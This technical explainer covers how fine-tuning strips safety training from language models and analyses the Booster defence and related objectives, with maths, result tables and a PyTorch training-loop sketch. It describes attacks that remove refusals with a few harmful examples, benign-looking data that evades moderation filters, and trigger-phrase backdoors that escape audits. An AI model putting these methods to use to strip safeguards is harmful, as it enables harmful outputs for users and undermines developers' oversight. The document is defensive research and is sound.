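# Training objectives meant to keep a language model safe through later fine-tuning: Booster, its relatives, and whether they hold

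## How fine-tuning removes safety training, and where a defence can act

Fine-tuning is the further training of a working language model on a smaller set of examples, to suit it to a particular task, tone or customer. Developers also use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. But a little more fine-tuning on the wrong examples, and sometimes on ordinary ones, can lead a model to answer requests it used to refuse. Some of the dozens of proposed defences try to make refusals survive later training by changing the training objective, the quantity that training minimises. One of these is Booster, which Tiansheng Huang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Its objective penalises how much a simulated step of harmful training would help an attacker. How much protection such an objective can give depends heavily on who runs the later training and how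 much freedom they have.

### What fine-tuning does to a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers written together as $\theta$. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies $m$ examples, each with a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions), a user's message $u_i$ and the answer $a_i$ that the model should learn to give. The loss, in the form that Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, give it, is

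$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i; \theta)$$

It is low when the model assigns the wanted answers a high probability. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient $\nabla L$ (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

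The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. One pass through all the examples is an epoch.

Safety training changes the weights in the same way. In the alignment stage, before release or before accepting users' data, a developer trains the model on alignment data, which pair harmful prompts with safe answers, usually refusals. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which raises the probability of answers that people prefer. The result is a particular setting of the weights, and the fine-tuning loss above contains no term that protects it. Harmful data pair harmful prompts with answers that comply, so gradient descent on them lowers the loss by making compliance more probable. Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a safety-trained model on a dataset that includes harmful data, often as a small share of otherwise ordinary examples.

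Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so that a weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ is a square matrix with 4,096 rows and $B$ has 16 columns (a LoRA rank of 16), this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* recommends LoRA because it is cheaper and needs less data, but says full fine-tuning can produce higher quality.

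### The findings of 2023 and how well they have aged

In autumn 2023, five groups reported within about five weeks that fine-tuning could remove safety training, according to *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey by the team behind Booster. Qi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could access only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions, had GPT-4 grade the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and reported the share that scored 5. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama-2's share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after only five gradient steps, and to 80.3% with fifty examples.

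They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training, which is harder to guard against. One epoch on Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday instructions and answers, raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and that of Llama-2 from 0.3% to 16.1%. (GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting rate differs from the earlier figure because the system prompts were different.) Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

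The effect persists in much newer models, but unevenly. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using only harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 of the LoRA runs on the seven main models. GSM8K (school maths problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions) mostly had little effect on refusals, though GSM8K raised compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 34–59% after LoRA on instruction-style data, and 54–84% after full fine-tuning on the same datasets. Repeating a run with another random seed typically changed the result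 by 5 points, and in one case by 26.

*RefusalGuard* (2026), by contrast, reports substantial safety losses after LoRA training on the maths problems in GSM8K, both in Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3.1-8B, the same model that kept refusing in the runs of Cao and colleagues. Different training settings may explain the disagreement, given what Qi and colleagues saw with learning rates and batch sizes, but neither result settles the question. A user with an unusual dataset would be unwise to assume that it is safe to train on.

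The evidence is clearer that fine-tuning on harmful data removes safety training. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which other researchers had already hardened. For each model, they found an attack that raised its StrongREJECT score above 0.74 with little loss of general ability. StrongREJECT rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is to someone making a harmful request. Larger size did not protect models in their smaller trials, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version under the same type of attack. All of this 2026 evidence comes from open-weight models of at most 70 billion parameters, so it applies less directly to the largest closed models.

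### What the training changes inside the model

Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training. Cao and colleagues tested one version of that idea. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the original models' internal activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the user's request, the probes separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

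The change appeared a few tokens later, just before the answer begins. There, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the models that still refused. So the network still carries the information that a request is harmful, but the link between that information and refusal weakens. A probe shows only what information the activations carry, not how the model uses it, so this result doesn't fully establish the cause. It does fit the speed of the damage, since five gradient steps seem too few to erase a concept but may be enough to change how the model responds to it.

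Huang and colleagues instead measured losses after fine-tuning Llama2-7B on film-review sentiment data mixed with varying shares of harmful data. The model's loss on its old alignment data rose with the share of harmful data. Training on harmful data alone lowered the average prediction loss on harmful data (the harmful loss), both for the training examples and for examples the model had never seen. A defender can therefore try to keep the model well fitted to the refusals in its alignment data or, as Booster does, try to keep the harmful loss from falling.

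### Who controls the later training

In a fine-tuning service, the provider trains its own copy of a model on data that users upload, without giving them access to the weights. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, OpenAI's service let the customer set only the number of epochs. The provider chooses the loss, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) and the learning rate. It can also add its own data to the mix or inspect the result before anyone uses it. Huang and colleagues assume this degree of control throughout their survey. They also assume that the provider has some harmful data for building the defence, different from the data that the attacker will upload. In their setting, the harmful upload need not be deliberate, since a firm might collect harmful examples by accident and never notice.

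An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published. Anyone who downloads it can choose the data, objective, optimiser and length of training, and can start again from the original file after an unsuccessful run. Hossain and colleagues model this by trying 40 configurations for each pairing of model and attack and keeping the most damaging one that leaves the model's abilities largely intact. This search counts towards the attack budget, which is the number of training steps, examples and trials an attacker uses. A defence that blocks 39 runs but not the fortieth has failed to protect an open-weight model. The same defence might still be useful in a fine-tuning service, where the provider fixes most of the settings and can make every user's run resemble the ones it has tested.

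*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides attackers' access more finely. Attackers may control training data, access the weights directly, use a fine-tuning interface, or distribute tampered adapters (the small add-on matrices that LoRA produces). Control of training data and use of an interface arise in a fine-tuning service, and direct access to the weights is the open-weight case. Tampered adapters mainly endanger the people who download them, which is a different problem.

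Fine-tuning services remain common in late 2026, although OpenAI, whose service featured in the early attacks, is withdrawing its own. It closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and will stop accepting new training jobs from active customers on January 6, 2027. Google, by contrast, made supervised fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Amazon Bedrock customers can tune Amazon's Nova models, several Llama models and Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku, according to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Microsoft also offers tuning for both closed and open-weight models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 and its own Phi-4.

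Many of the models that fine-tuning services offer are open-weight, so anyone who dislikes a service's controls can download the same model and train it elsewhere. For those models, a provider's safeguards mainly protect honest customers from accidents. Training methods are also changing. In May 2026, Microsoft gave approved customers access to reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, which rewards good answers and needs no fixed examples to copy. Of the 27 defences that Huang and colleagues tabulated in 2024, 25 had been tested only against supervised fine-tuning.

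### Where a defence can intervene

A provider can defend a model before, during or after the user's fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it can alter the alignment stage to make the model harder to corrupt, as Booster does. During fine-tuning, it can hold the weights near their starting point or mix alignment data into each batch. Afterwards, it can try to repair the model, for instance by finding the weights most responsible for harmful answers and setting them to zero. Huang and colleagues note that repeating the whole safety training after each job is unattractive because it costs too much and may spoil the customisation that the user paid for.

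Only the first of these options can be built into published weights. Hossain and colleagues point out that the other two need someone in central control of the fine-tuning, and nobody can force a person who has downloaded the weights to run a repair script. An alignment-stage defence can be used whether or not the fine-tuning is centrally controlled, which explains much of its appeal, but it has to be designed without knowledge of the later training.

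An objective-based defence changes the loss itself. In its simplest form the developer minimises

$$f(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta)$$

where $f$ is the ordinary loss on the training data, $R$ is a regulariser (a term that grows when the model has some unwanted property) and $\lambda$ sets how much that term counts. In the alignment stage, $f$ measures the fit to alignment data, and $R$ might measure how easily the model would learn from harmful data. In the fine-tuning stage, $f$ measures the fit to the user's data, and $R$ might measure how far the model has drifted from its safe starting point.

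Filtering removes suspect examples before training and does not change the loss. It helps, but some harmful examples get through. Huang and colleagues found that one moderation model missed 7.71% of harmful examples and removed 3.64% of harmless ones. Ten examples were enough to undo safety training in 2023, so a miss rate of that size could matter in a large upload. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no toxic content, which none of the moderation tools they tried flagged. Training on these raised GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0% to 87.3% on their harmfulness measure. A filter for harmful content also won't catch the Alpaca dataset, which contains nothing harmful.

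After fine-tuning, a provider can screen the model's answers, or audit the model before deployment, without changing its weights. Audits can miss harmful behaviour that depends on a trigger phrase. One model that Qi and colleagues trained gave answers graded most harmful to 4.2% of plain test prompts, and to 63.3% of the same prompts when they included the trigger. Filters and monitors are useful alongside a changed training objective when the provider runs the model as a service, but an attacker who has the weights can run the model without them.

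### How the tests measure success

Booster and many of the papers that followed it report two numbers. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to unseen harmful prompts that a classifier marks as unsafe, so lower is better. Fine-tune accuracy is the model's accuracy on the user's own task after fine-tuning. A defence has to do well on both, since a provider could keep any model safe by refusing to train it. Fine-tune accuracy is also a poor indicator of lost safety. In the sentiment experiments of Huang and colleagues, it hardly moved as the share of harmful data rose, so a customer who checked only the task would have noticed nothing wrong.

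The harmful score counts unsafe answers, whether or not they would be useful. The StrongREJECT score partly accounts for usefulness, because a judge model rates whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is. The choice of measure affects results. Across the attacks of Hossain and colleagues, rises in StrongREJECT correlated with rises on three other safety tests at between 0.54 and 0.71, which is moderate but too low to treat the tests as interchangeable. Percentages from different studies are even less comparable, because the prompts and judges differ. It is more reliable to compare a defended model with the undefended baseline, which is the same model without the defence, under the same attack.

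A fine-tuned model may look dangerous to the judge but be of little practical help to an attacker because it has lost general capability. To check for this, Hossain and colleagues usually use MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam of knowledge and reasoning. When their search maximised StrongREJECT with no other constraint, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. Their main results therefore include only attacks that lower a model's MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth of its original value.

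## The Booster objective: penalising what a harmful step would gain

Booster grew out of a comparison between two kinds of fine-tuning. In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a Llama2-7B model they had trained to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned it on only harmful data or only SST2, a dataset of film-review sentiment. Training on harmful data raised the harmful score substantially and, as in the same team's survey, reduced the harmful loss even on unseen examples. Training on SST2 hardly changed the harmful score and slightly increased the harmful loss.

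### Harmful perturbation

Each fine-tuning step moves the weights $w$ against the gradient on a random sample of the user's data. Huang and colleagues call a step on harmful data a harmful perturbation.

In 2025 slides on *Booster*, Huang assumes one example per batch, so every update is either wholly harmful or wholly harmless. In the paper's default setting, a batch holds ten examples and a tenth of the user's data is harmful, so a typical update averages one harmful gradient with nine harmless ones and still includes the harmful gradient at a tenth of its full strength.

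The *Booster* project page calls harmful perturbation "the root cause" of the loss of safety training, while the abstract of the published paper calls it "a probable cause", which is the better wording. Gradient descent on harmful data lowers the loss on those data almost by definition. It is more informative that the loss also falls on unseen harmful examples, and that fine-tuning on SST2 doesn't produce this drop. But SST2 is a very narrow task with one-word answers, and fine-tuning on Alpaca, which is just as harmless, did weaken refusals. So harmful perturbation can't be the only way to lose safety training.

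A provider that fine-tunes a model on users' data may not catch every harmful example, but it chooses the weights that fine-tuning starts from. Huang and colleagues therefore look for starting weights that make the model refuse harmful requests, and from which a training step on harmful data would do little to make it more harmful.

### The objective and its update

In the alignment stage, Booster minimises

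$$f(w) + \lambda\left[h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha \frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

Here $f(w)$ is the loss on alignment data, and $h(w)$ is the harmful loss, measured on harmful data that the defender holds. Dividing the gradient $\nabla h(w)$ by its length $\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert$ gives a unit vector in the same direction. $\alpha$ sets how far the simulated harmful step moves the weights, and $\lambda$ again sets how much the added term counts. The defaults are $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$.

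The second $h$ in the bracket is the harmful loss after the simulated step, so the bracket is how much one step of harmful training would lower the harmful loss. This is the attacker's gain, and it serves as the regulariser. After the simulated step, the training program computes a gradient at the shifted weights, then restores the original ones.

To minimise the objective, the program needs its gradient. Write $u$ for the direction $\nabla h(w)/\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert$ and $w' = w - \alpha u$ for the shifted weights. By the chain rule, the full gradient is

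$$\nabla f(w) + \lambda\left[\nabla h(w) - J^\top \nabla h(w')\right], \qquad J = \frac{\partial w'}{\partial w}$$

The matrix $J$ appears because a change in $w$ also changes the direction of the simulated step. It depends on the Hessian $H$, the table of second derivatives of $h$, which has a row and a column for every trainable number. For the single LoRA-adapted matrix described earlier, with about 131,000 trainable numbers, $H$ would have about 17 billion entries. Some methods multiply by a Hessian without writing it out, but they add computation to every step.

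Booster leaves $J$ out, in effect treating it as the identity matrix. With learning rate $\eta$, the update becomes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left(\nabla f(w_t) + \lambda\left[\nabla h(w_t) - \nabla h(w'_t)\right]\right)$$

which needs three ordinary gradients: one on alignment data, one on harmful data, and one on the same harmful data at the shifted weights. Huang and colleagues borrowed the shortcut from meta-learning, where researchers train a model to do well after a further step of training and face the same awkward matrix. Huang's advice in the slides is "Don't do anything complicated."

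### What the penalty does when the step is small

Huang and colleagues justify the shortcut by the computation it saves. A short calculation also shows how little the shortcut loses and what the penalty amounts to. The calculation is new here, except for its first result, which *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) also derives for BECON, a later defence with a similar penalty.

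For a small step, a Taylor expansion gives

$$h(w - \alpha u) \approx h(w) - \alpha\, u^\top \nabla h(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, u^\top H u$$

Since $u$ points along the gradient, $u^\top \nabla h(w)$ is just the gradient's length. The attacker's gain is therefore

$$h(w) - h(w') \approx \alpha \lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, u^\top H u$$

To first order, Booster penalises the size of the harmful gradient. With the default settings, the extra term is roughly $0.5\,\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert$.

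The update can be checked in the same way. Expanding the gradient at the shifted weights gives

$$\nabla h(w) - \nabla h(w') \approx \alpha H u$$

and $\alpha H u$ is exactly the gradient of $\alpha\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert$. So by subtracting one harmful gradient from another, Booster follows the slope of the gradient-size penalty without computing $H$.

The piece that the shortcut drops is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\, H\,(I - uu^\top)\,\nabla h(w')$$

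where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by $I - uu^\top$ removes the part that lies along $u$. The original gradient $\nabla h(w)$ lies wholly along $u$, so it disappears. What remains comes only from the change in the gradient over the simulated step, which is itself proportional to $\alpha$. The dropped piece is therefore of order $\alpha^2$, against order $\alpha$ for the piece that Booster keeps.

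This depends on the normalisation. If the simulated step were $\alpha\nabla h(w)$, without dividing by the gradient's length, the dropped piece would be about as large as the kept one, and the shortcut would lose half of the penalty's gradient. The direction would stay the same, so a larger $\lambda$ could make up the difference.

The dropped term has $\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert$ in its denominator, so the more Booster shrinks the harmful gradient, the smaller $\alpha$ has to be for the approximation to hold. Where the gradient is tiny, a fixed-length step may also overshoot the nearest minimum of the harmful loss. Huang and colleagues found that the defence worked with $\alpha$ at 0.01 and 0.1 but failed at 0.5. They suggest that training becomes unstable or that such a long step no longer imitates a real one.

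By keeping the harmful gradient small, Booster's penalty also limits, in principle, how far a step on harmless data such as Alpaca can lower the harmful loss, a benefit that the description of Booster doesn't bring out. Any small change $v$ in the weights, whatever data produced it, changes the harmful loss by about $v^\top\nabla h(w)$, which can't exceed $\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert$ in size. This limit applies only close to the starting weights, and refusals can weaken in ways that the average harmful loss doesn't measure.

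### Relatives of the same penalty

Gradient-size penalties are older than Booster. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, minimise

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert$$

to make networks perform better on new data. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this can be reduced to a form similar to theirs. The important difference is that Zhao, Zhang and Hu penalise the gradient of the same loss they are minimising, so a place where that loss is both low and flat is exactly what they want. Booster minimises one loss and flattens another. A place where the harmful loss is low and flat would satisfy the penalty, but that is not where a defender wants the model to be.

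In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) derive the same penalty from the sharpness of the harmful loss, which they define as the loss at the current weights minus its lowest value within a small distance of those weights. They estimate that lowest value with one normalised gradient step, which gives the bracketed term in Booster's objective. Their method also adjusts $\lambda$ at every step, setting it to zero whenever the refusal training is already reducing the sharpness fast enough. They note that the update is the same as Booster's if $\lambda$ is held constant.

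*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), another defence, also reuses the update. It describes the difference between the two harmful gradients as a measure of how quickly a harmful step can reduce the harmful loss. By the calculation above, that isn't quite right, because the speed is the size of the gradient, while the difference measures how the gradient changes along the step. On a perfectly straight slope, however steep, the two gradients are equal and their difference is zero. A harmful step down a steep one would reduce the harmful loss a lot, but Booster's penalty would not move the weights.

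### A one-parameter example

Suppose the model has a single weight $w$ and the harmful loss is $h(w) = w^2$, so the model has learned the harmful data perfectly when $w = 0$. Let the current weight be $w = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.1$.

The harmful loss is 9 and its gradient is 6. The normalised step moves the weight to 2.9, where the loss is 8.41. The attacker gains 0.59, compared with the first-order estimate of $0.1 \times 6 = 0.6$. The difference of 0.01 is the second-order term.

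At the shifted weight the gradient is 5.8, so the gradient of the penalty is $6 - 5.8 = 0.2$. This figure is exact because, with only one weight, the direction of the simulated step doesn't change as $w$ moves, so the shortcut leaves nothing out. Since the gradient is positive, gradient descent on the penalty lowers $w$. If we ignore $f$ and use $\lambda = 5$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the defender's update takes the weight from 3 to 2.9, which is the same move the attacker would have made.

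This happens because the curve is a bowl, with a slope that gets gentler towards the bottom, so the nearest point with a smaller harmful gradient also has a lower harmful loss. If the defender kept minimising only the penalty, $w$ would end up at or near zero. The attacker would then have nothing left to gain, because the model would already have learned the harmful data.

The function $h(w) = w^2/(1 + w^2)$ behaves differently. It has the same minimum but levels off towards 1 as $w$ grows. At $w = 3$ its value is 0.9 and its slope is 0.06, slightly less steep than at $w = 2.9$. The same penalty therefore pushes $w$ outwards, to a higher loss and a flatter part of the curve, which is what a defender would hope for.

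With many weights, the deciding quantity is $u^\top H u$, the curvature of the harmful loss along its own gradient. A small penalty step changes the harmful loss by about

$$-\eta\lambda\alpha\,\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert\; u^\top H u$$

The penalty lowers the harmful loss where the curvature is positive, as in the bowl, and raises it where the curvature is negative. The objective does not determine which case will occur during a language model's training.

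### The low starting loss

Something like the bowl seems to have affected the actual model. Huang and colleagues tracked both losses during the alignment stage, for plain supervised training on refusals and for Booster. The harmful loss is the loss on the harmful data that Booster trains with.

| Alignment steps | Plain training: alignment loss | Plain training: harmful loss | Booster: alignment loss | Booster: harmful loss |
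|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.284 | 1.582 | 1.284 | 1.582 |
| 2,000 | 0.119 | 3.017 | 0.146 | 1.582 |
| 6,000 | 0.024 | 4.415 | 0.042 | 1.770 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 3.920 | 0.019 | 1.736 |

Both models learned the refusals almost perfectly. In plain training, learning them also made the harmful answers much less likely, more than doubling the harmful loss. Under Booster, the harmful loss stayed close to its starting value. If these losses are averaged per token, as is usual, the undefended model gave the tokens of harmful answers a typical probability of about 2%, compared with about 18% for Booster's model.

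Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on data that was 10% harmful. Booster's harmful loss started lower than the undefended model's, which is a worse starting point, but it fell slowly while the undefended model's dropped steeply. After 2,000 steps, Booster's loss was well above the undefended model's. Its harmful score stayed low, while the undefended model's climbed.

The paper calls the low start "a strange phenomenon". In the slides, Huang sketches the ideal result, in which the harmful loss stays constant however many harmful steps the attacker takes, and points out the gap between the starting point in that sketch and the real one. The authors conjecture that the regulariser changes how refusal training generalises to the harmful loss. The small-step calculation suggests more specifically that refusal training pushes the harmful loss up, the penalty pushes it down wherever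 the curvature is positive, and the two roughly cancel. This explanation fits the reported losses, but they don't confirm it, because the paper doesn't report gradient sizes or curvatures.

The form of the loss makes positive curvature plausible. For a token to which the model gives probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and its slope with respect to the model's raw score for that token has size $1 - p$. This slope is near its maximum when a harmful token is very unlikely and approaches zero only as the token becomes certain, so at the final layer, smaller harmful gradients go with lower harmful loss. The loss can be both high and flat only if the weights in earlier layers are arranged so that small changes to them barely move the scores of harmful tokens.

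But the low start probably doesn't fully explain Booster's slow fall. If every token had the typical probability, raising it from 2% to 18% would reduce the final-layer slope only from 0.98 to 0.82. A much slower fall would need some other change in the model, such as weights with less influence over the harmful tokens.

A model with a fairly low harmful loss can still refuse harmful requests, because the loss averages over every token of a compliant answer and scores each token as though the model had already written the ones before it. The model can be good at continuing such an answer and still almost never begin one. In an answer of 100 tokens, cutting the probability of the first token from 50% to 0.1% adds only 0.06 to the average loss. When a model refuses despite a low harmful loss, this suggests that it can still write the harmful answer and that its safety depends largely on how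 it begins its reply.

### Does a small harmful gradient mean the harm is already learned?

In the BECON paper, Nguyen and colleagues take up this worry and reject it. If the curvature of the harmful loss lies between $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ in every direction, with both positive, then the distance between the current harmful loss and its minimum $h^*$ satisfies

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_{\max}} \le h(w) - h^* \le \frac{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_{\min}}$$

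In the one-parameter bowl, the curvature is 2 everywhere, both sides equal $36/4 = 9$, and the gradient determines the remaining loss exactly. With many weights, $\sigma_{\min}$ can be close to zero, as in a long valley with a nearly level floor. The right-hand side is then very large, and the harmful loss can be far above its minimum even where the gradient is small.

The argument shows that a small gradient needn't mean a low harmful loss, but it is of limited help to Booster, which lacks BECON's extra terms meant to drive $\sigma_{\min}$ down. The inequality also assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped everywhere, which isn't true of language models. Nguyen and colleagues report that before any attack their model refused at least as well as the undefended one, with a harmful score of 0.67 against 0.81. But that score measures the model's answers, and Booster's figures show that a model can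 refuse reliably while its harmful loss remains comparatively low.

The same figures count against the claim by Nguyen and colleagues, in *Antibody*, that minimising the alignment loss forces the model to keep a high harmful loss. In Booster's training run, the alignment loss fell by more than 98% while the harmful loss rose by only a tenth. Antibody's adaptive $\lambda$ and other terms may produce a different balance, but fitting refusals closely doesn't by itself guarantee a high harmful loss.

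### Why the alignment loss has to supply the refusals

Booster computes the bracket on harmful data alone, so the bracket does not reward refusal. It is small for a model that refuses and sits on a flat part of the harmful loss, which is the intended result. It is also small for a model that already complies fluently, since further harmful training would change it little, and for a broken model whose output hardly responds to small changes in its weights. Only the alignment loss $f$ distinguishes the first model from the other two. In *Antibody*, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the harmful loss alone in their own version would encourage harmful answers, so the alignment loss has to prevent that.

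The defence TAR takes a more direct approach and rewards a high harmful loss after the simulated step. Huang and colleagues first tried something similar, but the model collapsed. Its harmful loss rose sharply until it answered every prompt by repeating a single word. The loss $-\log p$ has no upper limit, so training can keep improving such an objective by making harmful answers less likely, even if this damages everything else the model does. Penalising the difference between two harmful losses removes that incentive, because raising both by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged, but it also removes any direct pressure to keep the harmful loss high.

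The balance between the two terms therefore matters a great deal. In one set of runs, Huang and colleagues varied $\lambda$ and measured the harmful score after fine-tuning on partly harmful data. It was 27.0 with no penalty and 8.3 at the default $\lambda = 5$, but 77.2 at $\lambda = 100$, far worse than with no defence. They suggest that such a heavy penalty keeps the model from fitting the alignment data properly. A second possibility, based on the small-step calculation, is that a strong penalty lowers the harmful loss before the attack begins. Scores taken only after the attack can't distinguish the two explanations, but in both the penalty outweighs the term that teaches the model to refuse.

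## Putting the objective into a training loop

The PyTorch-style sketch below implements Booster's update on a single GPU. `lam` stands for $\lambda$.

```python
# With LoRA, only the adapter's numbers are trainable
params = [p for p in model.parameters() if p.requires_grad]

def gradient(batch):
    loss = model(**batch).loss
    return torch.autograd.grad(loss, params)

for align_batch, harm_batch in zip(align_data, harm_data):
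    g_align = gradient(align_batch)       # refusals, at w
    g_harm = gradient(harm_batch)         # harmful data, at w

    # One length for the whole gradient, not one per matrix
    length = torch.sqrt(sum(g.float().pow(2).sum() for g in g_harm)) + 1e-7

    saved = [p.detach().clone() for p in params]
    with torch.no_grad():
        for p, g in zip(params, g_harm):
            p.sub_(alpha * g / length)    # simulated harmful step

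    g_shifted = gradient(harm_batch)      # same harmful batch, at w'

    with torch.no_grad():
        for p, old in zip(params, saved):
            p.copy_(old)                  # back to w

    for p, a, h, s in zip(params, g_align, g_harm, g_shifted):
        p.grad = a + lam * (h - s)        # combined gradient

    optimizer.step()                      # the only lasting update
    optimizer.zero_grad()
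```

The paper by Huang and colleagues lists the same steps, except that the last one is plain gradient descent. Their experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that scales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients and also shrinks the weights slightly at every step (weight decay).

### Why a standard trainer isn't enough

Most people who fine-tune models use a ready-made trainer instead of writing the training loop themselves. The trainer takes a batch, computes one loss, runs one backward pass (the computation that turns a loss into gradients) and calls the optimiser. Booster builds on the `Trainer` from Hugging Face, a company that maintains popular open-source libraries for language models.

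The simplest way to customise that trainer is to supply a loss function. According to Hugging Face's *Trainer features*, this function runs after the forward pass and only defines how to compute the loss from the model's outputs. By then the model has already processed the batch, so the function cannot change the weights used to process it.

A programmer can also replace the `compute_loss` method, which includes the forward pass. Hugging Face's *Subclassing Trainer methods* gives the example of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. DPO needs log-probabilities from two models, but it still produces a single loss, so one backward pass gives the right gradient. Booster must finish a backward pass on harmful data to work out where to move the weights, then run another with the weights moved. It therefore replaces the `training_step` method,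 which normally runs the backward pass before returning the loss, as the forum post *Question about training_step Function in Class Trainer* points out.

`compute_loss` can compute the whole objective if it evaluates the model with a shifted copy of its weights and treats the direction of the shift as a constant. But the program must then keep the intermediate results of all three losses in memory until the final backward pass.

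### The authors' code

The official repository, git-disl/Booster, replaces the training step in a class called `BoosterAlignmentTrainer`, and its front page shows an excerpt of the code. Huang and colleagues compute the harmful gradient first, the shifted harmful gradient second and the alignment gradient last. The order doesn't matter as long as the alignment gradient comes from the original weights.

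The excerpt isn't safe to copy on its own, because it shows neither a reset of the stored gradients between passes nor the restoration of the weights. The sketch above avoids the first problem by using `torch.autograd.grad`, which returns a fresh gradient each time. The excerpt uses the more common `backward()`, which adds each new gradient to the total already stored. Without resets, the second reading would be the sum of both harmful gradients, and the final combination would come to

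$$\nabla f(w') + \nabla h(w) - (\lambda - 1)\nabla h(w')$$

With $\lambda = 5$ and a short simulated step, this is roughly $\nabla f - 3\nabla h$. Training would then push the harmful loss up without limit, much as the early objective did when it made the authors' model collapse. Leaving out the restoration would instead leave a real harmful step of length 0.1 in the model at every iteration.

The full trainer very probably contains both missing steps. In the paper's run, the harmful loss ended only about a tenth above its starting value, which would be strange if the objective rewarded raising it.

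Hossain and colleagues wrote their own implementation of Booster based on the published algorithm, and their toolkit applies it to a model with one command. To check it, they ran a LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B. The StrongREJECT score after the attack was 0.18 without Booster and 0.03 with it. The score moved in the right direction, but the attack was mild, since the undefended model reached only 0.18. The check would probably detect a training loop that did nothing, but it might not detect one with the wrong step length.

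### Settings and cost

Huang and colleagues used these settings for the alignment stage:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Trainable weights | LoRA, rank 32, LoRA alpha 4 |
| Optimiser | AdamW, learning rate $5 \times 10^{-4}$, weight decay 0.1 |
| Batch size | 10 |
| Length | 20 epochs |
| Alignment data | 5,000 examples |
| Harmful data | 5,000 examples |
| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | 5 |
| Simulated step $\alpha$ | 0.1 |

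This works out at 500 steps per epoch and 10,000 in all. Both datasets derive from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful prompts with safe and unsafe answers. LoRA multiplies the added matrix $BA$ by LoRA alpha divided by the rank, here 4/32, or one eighth. LoRA alpha is unrelated to Booster's $\alpha$. The later fine-tuning stage used the same optimiser and batch size, with a learning rate 50 times smaller.

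A provider has to choose $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ before it knows what its users will upload. The Booster paper lists this as a limitation, since the best values differ between tasks.

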